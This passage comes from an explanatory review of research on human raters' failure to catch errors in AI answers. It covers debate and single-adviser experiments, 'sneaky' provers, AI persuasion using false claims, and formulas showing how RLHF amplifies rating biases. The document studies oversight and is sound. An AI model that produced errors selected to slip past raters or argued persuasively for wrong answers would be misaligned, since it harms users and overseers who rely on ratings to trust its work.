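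Money at stake could also make people value accuracy more. Most decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study affected what participants earned, whereas nothing in the other experiments depended on whether the advice was good. Preference data don't consistently show that higher stakes weaken the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided conversations by how consequential the user's claim was. From low to high stakes, the preference for agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 percentage points in Anthropic's data but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 on Chatbot Arena. High stakes may make people more careful when they are only playing the part of a user, as the crowdworkers in Anthropic's data were, and more eager for reassurance when they are actual users, as Chatbot Arena's voters were. However, the two datasets differ in too many other ways to establish this.

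## Errors that raters miss

Preferences for length, confidence or agreement do the most harm when the favoured answer is wrong and the rater doesn't notice. Four studies from 2022 to 2024 tested how often raters overlook mistakes in text, code and medicine. Their models were much weaker than today's.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked OpenAI's labelers to criticise summaries, some with a deliberately hidden flaw. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) showed programmers ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) had OpenAI's contractors review code containing planted bugs. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the public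 to judge GPT-3's answers to patients. It appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

| Study | Raters | Time and workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues: summaries | OpenAI's labelers | No time limit | Missed 73% of planted flaws |
| Kabir and colleagues: programming answers | 12 programmers, mostly students | About two minutes per answer | Overlooked the errors in 39% of wrong answers |
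| McAleese and colleagues: code | Contractors with a median of five years' Python | Median of about 50 minutes per item | Missed more planted bugs than AI reviewers did |
| Shekar and colleagues: medical advice | 96 people recruited online | Ten answers of about 40 words each | Called 87% of low-accuracy answers valid |

The percentages don't show which domain is hardest, because the errors differed in difficulty and the studies counted different things.

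### Summaries and general answers

In the summary experiment, one labeler wrote a summary with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. A second labeler then received the summary and its source, a passage of up to 3,840 tokens (nearly 3,000 words), and listed every criticism they could think of. The first labeler checked the list and found the planted flaw in it 27% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

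The instructions asked labelers to take enough time to cover all possible criticisms in at least 90% of cases. But they also told labelers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some may never have reached the sentence that exposed the flaw. A labeler who missed the planted flaw also didn't necessarily approve the summary, since they could mark it down for something else.

If five labelers each had a 27% chance of spotting a flaw and worked independently, at least one would spot it 79% of the time, but a majority would spot it only 13% of the time. Developers who keep only the majority verdict would therefore miss most of the flaws that at least one labeler spotted, unless those who spotted a flaw could explain it to the others.

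Evidence about ordinary chatbot answers is less direct. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better. Yet the training did not improve the models' accuracy on a benchmark of factual questions, and sometimes lowered it. One model's answer about two machine learning methods had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but all its claims about the methods were wrong.

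Gudibande and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers without expertise or much time missed such errors. This is plausible, but nobody counted how many errors they missed. The crowdworkers judged answers to different prompts from those in the benchmark, and the training made the models much better at following instructions, so some of the high ratings were probably deserved. The 70% figure also includes ties, which a rater who can't tell two answers apart may choose often.

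### Code

Errors in code should be easier to catch because a reviewer can run the code. The 12 programmers in the Stack Overflow study could run code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow itself, and all of them tried code from at least one answer. But they had only 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and each covered about five questions.

The resulting miss rate of 39% is very approximate because participants rated only 56 of ChatGPT's answers. If five-eighths of these were wrong, as in the full set of questions, the rate is based on about 35 judgments and has a margin of error of at least 16 points. On average, participants did rate ChatGPT's answers lower for correctness than the human ones, at 3.21 out of 5 compared with 4.41.

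In one study, raters preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. If their preference had been unrelated to correctness, about 63% would have been expected to be wrong. With only around 20 choices, the gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that raters chose ChatGPT's answers mainly when those were right.

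The contractors in the OpenAI study had far more time and belonged to the pool whose judgments trained ChatGPT. They could run code, consult reference manuals and decline unsuitable tasks. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, so the researchers knew which bugs it contained. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors. If anything, the test favoured the contractors, because the people inserting the bugs had instructions to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

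McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews and attribute the missed bugs mainly to the reviews being too short, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Fifty minutes was apparently enough time to write longer reviews.

The code was also short and never spanned multiple files. Reviewing a large change to an existing program is probably harder, since a bug may depend on lines that are far apart and look harmless individually.

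### Medical advice

Shekar and colleagues had four physicians rate the accuracy of 150 medical answers from GPT-3, and the physicians rated 44% of them as low accuracy. Members of the public then judged a selection of these answers and some written by doctors, without knowing who had written which. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers.

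These verdicts contain little information about accuracy. Someone who used them to choose between a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy answer, tossing a coin when both verdicts were the same, would pick the more accurate answer 54% of the time.

But the 87% figure probably overstates how often people accepted false advice. An answer counted as low accuracy if three of the four physicians replied "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The physicians also knew an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while six others who didn't know it rated the two about equally. Some of the errors the public "missed" may therefore reflect the physicians' distrust of AI.

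The AI answers probably did so well partly because they were clearly written. Participants rated them about 4.5 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.0 for the doctors' answers. Length can't explain the difference, because the AI answers were, if anything, slightly shorter.

### Why raters judge by appearance

Checking an answer takes much longer than noticing that it reads well, and checking often doesn't change the rater's verdict. If 90% of answers are correct, a rater who accepts every answer will be right 90% of the time while missing every error. Perfect checking would raise the rater's accuracy by only ten percentage points.

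Raters have less incentive to check answers as models improve. If 98% of answers are correct, a rater who accepts every answer is right 98% of the time, and a developer who audits a random sample of verdicts can hardly tell that rater from a careful one. To measure how often a rater misses errors, the developer needs a set of answers already known to be wrong.

Raters' own accounts fit this explanation. Seven of Kabir and colleagues' 12 participants said logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had led them to believe wrong answers. Participants often failed to notice errors that they could have found only by running code or working through long documentation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and found the mental load overwhelming.

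Users also describe looking for signs of poor quality. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements by a model. Of these, 58% said they recognized hallucinations mainly by poor content. People who rely on this cue will tend to catch errors in bad answers and miss errors in otherwise good ones. They may never learn what they missed, and 14% of all participants were unsure whether they had encountered any hallucinations.

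Omissions are especially hard to spot because nothing on the page looks suspicious. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, explains that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. In the summary experiment, the largest gain from AI help was in criticisms about points that a summary had failed to cover. Labelers working alone had presumably overlooked many of these points.

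### Time, expertise and knowing what to look for

None of these studies varied only the time limit. Programmers with two minutes per answer caught about 61% of wrong answers, and labelers with no time limit found 27% of planted flaws, but the labelers' task was harder. More time probably helps some raters, though the short reviews by OpenAI's contractors suggest that many would not use it.

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps raters catch errors. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' familiarity with a topic and their tendency to overlook errors, but their study had only 12 participants and could detect only a large effect. Six of the participants blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed. McAleese and colleagues found that some contractors clearly lacked the knowledge they needed, despite years of experience with the programming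 language. General skill may matter less than knowledge of the specific library or subject.

Even specialists can overlook types of error they aren't thinking about. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a test in which ten experts evaluated AI answers to scholarly questions. At first, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination. They mostly missed invented citation details, and one noticed such an error only because it involved their own name. With a checklist of error types, five of the ten found faulty citations.

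The experts used the checklist in the second part of the test, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But the result agrees with Hosking and colleagues, who observed that crowdworkers' overall scores followed errors more closely when the workers had just searched for errors. Developers could also easily use a checklist in ordinary rating work. Its weakness is that it directs attention to errors someone has already thought of.

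Reviewers catch more errors when they can compare an output with the facts. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who was present at a consultation, or who has the recording, can see directly that a note is wrong, whereas an annotator checking a chatbot's answer about medicine or history usually has to find the facts first. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, participants also accepted fewer wrong moves when the AI's reply included a description they could compare with the instruction.

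### Help from AI critiques

Another way to make checking easier is to have a model point out possible faults. Saunders and colleagues gave some labelers up to eight AI-written critiques of each summary, which they could use, edit or ignore. These labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone, and took only slightly longer.

The critiques also helped labelers find faults in summaries that a model had written normally. Labelers found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries when working alone and in 78% with the critiques. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Unaided labelers had therefore probably missed many faults, though most of the additional faults were minor.

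Labelers may have simply been agreeing with bad critiques. To check this, the people who wrote the summaries with planted flaws judged every criticism of those summaries. They considered 71% of the criticisms valid when labelers had help and 73% without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

In the OpenAI code study, McAleese and colleagues also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training answers, mostly for non-programming tasks, that a first rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

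The comparison suggests that the first raters missed real problems, but it doesn't show that critiques help raters find four times as many. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, which were already more likely to be faulty. A confident critique might also persuade a contractor that a good answer is wrong. CriticGPT reported bugs that didn't exist and made trivial complaints much more often than people did.

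Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they were likely to miss any bug that CriticGPT had missed. A critic model may also leave out faults it can recognise. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models.

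### Experts reviewing current models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show more about how experts check AI output than about how much they miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 wrote some of the reviews. Several of these AI reviews claimed that a paper's code contained mistakes, and the scientists had to decide whether the claims were right.

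Some of the experts did not check fully. One wrote, "I didn't manually go through the code to verify the claim." Another thought the AI seemed correct but had not read all of the code, and so could not rule out that the supposedly missing step was somewhere else. In other comments, experts mentioned checking with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. These individual remarks don't show how common unchecked verdicts were, but they do show that checking even a single claim can be too much work for an expert. A long AI-written report may contain dozens of claims.

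Doctors can also accept drafts too readily. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, in some cases by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors showed some automation bias, a tendency to rely on automated suggestions without enough scrutiny. Asking the AI to make the edits saved effort but introduced errors.

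It is unclear whether people miss more errors from current models than they did from GPT-3 or early ChatGPT. Current models make fewer errors, but that doesn't lower the miss rate, the share of remaining errors that raters overlook. If the obvious errors disappeared first, the rate has probably risen. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers found nothing to criticise in under 15% of summaries from the weakest models and over 30% of those from the best. Some of that difference must be due to better summaries, but the rest may be due to faults that were harder to see.

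### Errors selected for going unnoticed

A miss rate applies to the particular set of errors it was measured on, and it can change a great deal if the errors are chosen differently. Suppose 80% of a model's errors are obvious and raters miss 20% of them, while the other 20% are subtle and raters miss 80% of them. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

A second rater who sees only the wrong answers that a first rater accepted will miss 50% of them. This is because the first rater missed equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors (each 16% of the original total), so half the errors the second rater sees are subtle. The table shows the results for other ways of choosing the errors, assuming that raters judge independently.

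| Errors in the test | Share that are subtle | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by an earlier rater | 6% | 24% |
| All the model's errors | 20% | 32% |
| Accepted by one earlier rater | 50% | 50% |
| Accepted by three earlier raters | 94% | 76% |
| Chosen by a model that knows which errors are subtle | 100% | 80% |

In general, if *m* is the average miss rate and *V* is the variance in miss rates between errors, the miss rate among errors that one rater has already accepted is

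*m* + *V*/*m*

Selection therefore raises the miss rate unless all errors are equally easy to notice. In the example, *V* is 0.0576, so the miss rate rises by 0.18, from 0.32 to 0.50.

Training on human approval tends to select for errors that raters miss, because it makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of answer that raters accepted. A miss rate measured before training can therefore underestimate the rate for the trained model. Wen and colleagues measured false positive rates before and after RLHF, and a later section discusses their results.

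The planted errors in the OpenAI experiments give some idea of the effect. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder for people to catch than natural ones from ChatGPT's output, and more severe on average. But a rater had already noticed every natural bug in their sample, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Leaving out the bugs that everyone had missed makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are. Planted errors are also an imperfect model of selected ones, because a person who edits a bug into a program may not think of the errors that thousands of rounds of training would select.

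Selecting the answers that raters approve also removes some errors. Suppose 40% of the answers in the example are wrong and raters accept 90% of the correct ones. Then only 19% of the accepted answers are wrong. The accepted answers are better on average, but their remaining errors are harder to find.

Clinicians may already be missing subtle errors in AI drafts more often than obvious ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined AI-drafted replies to patients, which clinicians could use or ignore. The drafts they used contained 0.27 errors on average, compared with 0.69 for the others. However, a larger share of the errors in the used drafts were subtle faults of clinical reasoning, such as failing to refer a patient for more urgent care or to consider other diagnoses. An automated system counted the errors, and clinicians may have corrected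 some before sending the messages, so the figures don't show how many reached patients.

If developers give raters an AI critic, training will favour errors that both the rater and the critic miss. There should be fewer of these than errors that raters miss alone. But McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases, which a model could also learn to exploit.

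## Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

A model can argue for a wrong answer as well as make errors that raters overlook. Researchers study this by assigning a person or a model a right or wrong answer to defend to a judge who can't easily check it. If skill in argument helps correct answers more than wrong ones, rewarding persuasive outputs will also tend to reward correct ones. But a rater's approval becomes weaker evidence of correctness as models grow more persuasive if that skill helps both equally.

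### One adviser or two opposing sides

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The experts could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. In a debate, two experts defended opposite answers. In a "consultancy", one expert defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. The experts were either GPT-4 or people, most of them from a university debating team.

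*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with a stronger AI expert. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer.

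| Who argued | Two sides | One adviser | No argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Hearing both sides helped judges when the experts argued well. Human advisers assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges' overall accuracy of 74% with these advisers implies that they accepted correct answers about 88% of the time, so they still learned something from a single adviser. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to reveal which side it was on.

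The result from Khan and colleagues is firmer than the ten-point advantage of debate over a single human adviser. That advantage is only just statistically significant, and Michael and colleagues added the single-adviser condition partway through the project, after the mix of participants had changed.

Most wrong verdicts with a single adviser occurred because the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence from the adviser. This happened in 52% of wrong verdicts with human advisers and 74% with GPT-4-Turbo. A judge who sees no quotation that contradicts the adviser's answer can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is withholding one.

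Ordinary preference judgments fall between the two designs. The rater sees two answers, but neither responds to the other, and both may support the same wrong conclusion. Michael and colleagues regard their single adviser as a worst case of RLHF because it intends to deceive and is wrong half the time, which is more often than a chatbot usually is.

### What more persuasive skill does

Khan and colleagues varied persuasive skill by using different models and changing how many candidate arguments each could choose from. The judges in these tests were AI models. They became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

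Arithmetic accounts for part of the difference. Suppose an adviser is right a share *r* of the time and the judge accepts a share *A* of its answers. If *A* is greater than *r*, some of the accepted answers must be wrong, and the judge's accuracy can be at most

1 + *r* − *A*

If an adviser is right half the time and persuades the judge 90% of the time, the judge can be at most 60% accurate. If a model is right 80% of the time and raters accept 90% of its answers, they must be accepting at least half of its wrong ones. In a debate, by contrast, only one side can win, so the debaters' average win rate stays at 50% however skilled they are. Greater skill therefore raises the judge's accuracy whenever it helps the correct side more than the wrong one.

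Skill did help the correct side more in these debates, and the judges' mistakes suggest why. Judges most often chose the wrong answer because the correct side had failed to use good evidence from the story. This was the cause of 46% of wrong verdicts with human debaters and 67% with AI debaters. A better debater would have found that evidence, but a better debater on the other side might also have found a cleverer defence of the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues point out that such missed defences are much harder to spot in a transcript.

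The evidence from human judges is weaker. Khan and colleagues tried two less persuasive models as debaters, and people judged those debates less accurately. However, their accuracy was about the same with both models, even though AI judges had rated one far more persuasive, and the questions differed from those in the main test. In the earlier study, replacing GPT-4 with human experts raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it with a single adviser from 80% to 74%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance.

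### Solutions that are hard to check

Training can make answers harder to judge even when nobody rewards persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible.

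Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They saw right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Their accuracy fell as the model's training went on, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

The result shows that a model can become more correct while people become worse at telling when it is correct. It doesn't show that the model became better at fooling people, because the errors include rejecting right solutions as well as accepting wrong ones. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a human check would be most useful.

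Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check. A much smaller model, the checker, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model earned reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, contractors became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these about as accurately as solutions from before training. The model also solved substantially more problems than it had at the start, though fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

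The main experiment collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, excluding four whose answers looked like guessing. The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on these solutions fell from round to round, but practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose avoiding the loss in correctness by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the finished solution so that it is easy to check.

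Checkability training used an answer key to determine the reward, so a model in the helpful role got no reward for a convincing wrong solution. The training therefore isn't evidence that persuasion favours truth by itself. Ordinary human ratings don't have this safeguard.

### Political persuasion

The largest study of persuasion concerns political opinions rather than questions with known answers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The study, later published in *Science*, measured how far people moved towards the model's assigned position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84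 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on copies of successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, could be chance | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The first row is the closest to RLHF. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. On commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies differed less. The third row compares two similarly sized versions of a model. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI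 changed in training between the two versions, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to human ratings in particular.

Models persuaded mainly by making more factual claims. Telling them to supply facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's values, but it also made their claims less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this instruction and 78% of the time with others.

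When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. They conclude that false claims were more likely a by-product of persuasion than its cause.

Making models more persuasive can add many false claims as a by-product. In the average conversation, models made 5.6 checkable claims, of which about one (16.0%) was inaccurate. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they made 22.1, of which between six and seven (29.7%) were inaccurate. The persuasive effect rose from 9.4 to 15.9 points, so listeners evidently didn't penalise the extra false claims enough to cancel the benefit of hearing more claims. We can't tell from this study whether models argue better for true conclusions, because most political opinions aren't true or false.

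### True and false answers compared

Several experiments since 2025 have directly compared arguments for right and wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people taking a quiz towards a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, raising quiz scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones. The researchers suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction, which fits raters' tendency to trust an assertive tone.

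*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who start out confident are easier to persuade of correct answers than of wrong ones. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.5 changed students' minds when its assigned answer differed from theirs.

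| Student's starting point | Model argued for the truth | Model argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Close to guessing | 76% | 82% |
| Very confident | 84% | 57% |

The figures for confident students pool two experiments and come from their first conversation, before they knew anything about the adviser's record. The figures for students who were close to guessing come from one experiment, and the six-point difference could be due to chance.

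If the adviser is right half the time, confident students who argue with it end up right about 64% of the time, up from 50% before the conversation. Students who were close to guessing did not improve, with accuracy of 51% before the conversation and 47% after. So truth had an advantage only when people already had some knowledge, but raters most need arguments on questions they know little about.

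In a further experiment, the model often talked students out of correct answers, even though they had given those answers with 95% confidence on average. Conversations succeeded 42% of the time, while a message that only named the wrong answer succeeded 17% of the time. Most of the effect therefore came from the argument or the exchange rather than from deference to an AI.

Feedback made students more likely to believe an adviser with a good record, even when it argued for a wrong answer. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right until then persuaded them of a wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

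In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The ordinary version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

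The largest changes in belief were more common among people who heard the true side. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against the theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. Decisive evidence probably exists more often for the true side, although the average shift in belief doesn't show this.

Participants rated the misleading arguments stronger than the accurate ones, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person who heard the false case would rate it higher than another person rated the true case about 59% of the time. Participants also found the misleading model more collaborative. They may have partly been responding to agreement, since they had picked theories they already found partly credible. A developer who trained on these ratings would still reward the version that misled people.

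### Where truth gets its advantage

Truth has a much larger advantage when the persuader cannot invent evidence. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11.0. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

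The genuine quotations in the debate experiments had a similar role. When Khan and colleagues removed them in a test with AI judges, the judges became less accurate with both debates and single advisers, because the wrong side could make up its own version of the story. The judges were most accurate when they saw quotations and no arguments. In that test, arguing without quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one, even with an opponent present.

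Hearing an opposing debater still helps judges who already have beliefs about the topic, though less than one might expect from the story experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and changed from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one adviser. Among people who began with mainstream views, the single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. A single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

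In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 judgments. If so, the final figure is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

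Correction can also work after people have been persuaded. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims from the first, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But someone has to know which claims were false, and a rater who approves an answer and moves on never sees the rebuttal.

Some of the apparent advantage of true answers comes from the models rather than the judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) presents its main finding as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a model may argue badly against its own beliefs because its training discouraged dishonesty, and it would argue just as sincerely for a mistaken belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, which protects users but does not show how convincing it could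 have been.

Selecting for persuasiveness can shrink the advantage of arguing for the right answer. When Khan and colleagues picked the most convincing of several arguments from a single adviser, advisers defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. The researchers attribute this to earlier training, which they say had left the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve.

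## How a bias in ratings becomes a trained behaviour

A bias in ratings passes first into the reward model and then into the model trained on its scores. Either step can shrink or enlarge the bias. Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics of both steps for sycophancy, but their main results apply equally to any other detectable feature of an answer, such as length, lists or confident wording.

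### The trained model as a reweighted starting model

Take a single prompt. The starting model gives each possible answer y a probability π₀(y), and the reward model gives it a score r(y). Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the new model's answers, and it is zero only if the probabilities are unchanged. β is the strength of optimisation. When β is large, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small.

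The best possible probabilities are

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr(y)) over the starting model's answers and makes the new probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

(1/β) × [ln Z − KL(π, π\*)]

Z does not depend on π, so training can reduce only the remaining divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the probability of each existing answer by a weight, w = e^(βr), and rescales the results to sum to 1, without adding any new answers.

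### When a behaviour becomes more common

Let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest. Its share after training is the weighted average E[g × w] / E[w], where E means an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the original share, E[g], leaves

change in share = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

The denominator is always positive. A behaviour therefore grows exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight, meaning that answers with the behaviour have a higher average weight than answers without it. If the original share is p and the average weights are m₁ with the behaviour and m₀ without it, the formula becomes

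change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[w]

If the starting model always or never shows the behaviour on a prompt, p(1 − p) is zero and training doesn't change the behaviour's frequency, however biased the reward is. For example, a model that corrects a false claim every time never produces an answer that agrees with it, so training has no such answers to reinforce.

When optimisation is weak, w is close to 1 + βr, and the change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × (the difference in average reward between the two groups), so only the averages matter. As optimisation gets stronger, the highest scores matter more because the exponential magnifies them. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false claim and all score 1. The other half correct it, with 99% of these corrections scoring 0 and 1% scoring 3. Agreement has the higher average reward and rises from 50% to 70% at β = 1. At β = 3 it falls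 to 20%, because the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh all the other answers. Similarly, a reward model that prefers corrections on average can still push a model towards sycophancy if a few very persuasive flattering answers get the top scores.

### A behaviour that starts at 20%

Suppose a behaviour appears in 20% of answers, and raters choose an answer that has it over an equally good one without it 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for the behaviour is ln(1.5), or 0.41. If quality varies in the same way among answers with and without the behaviour, the variation cancels and m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β. The new share is then

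0.2 × 1.5^β / (0.2 × 1.5^β + 0.8)

The table gives the result for this and other starting shares.

| Starting share | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 36.8% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 36.0% | 65.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 88.4% | 98.3% |

A model that starts out showing the behaviour in 50% of its answers and is trained at β = 1 ends up with the raters' 60–40 split. Above β = 1, training exaggerates the raters' preference, and at β = 5 the model shows the behaviour in 88% of its answers. A small bias in the ratings can therefore produce a much larger bias in the model, even if the raters make no further errors.

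### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, has a similar formula. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. If no two answers tie,

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This result is exact, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning describes an ideal that real training only approaches. It also depends on the ranking of the answers, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. If every answer with the behaviour scored even slightly higher than every answer without it, the share would rise from 20% to 1 − 0.8^N, or 67% for N = 5. In practice, other differences between answers also affect the ranking, so a small bonus has a smaller effect than this.

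### From votes to reward

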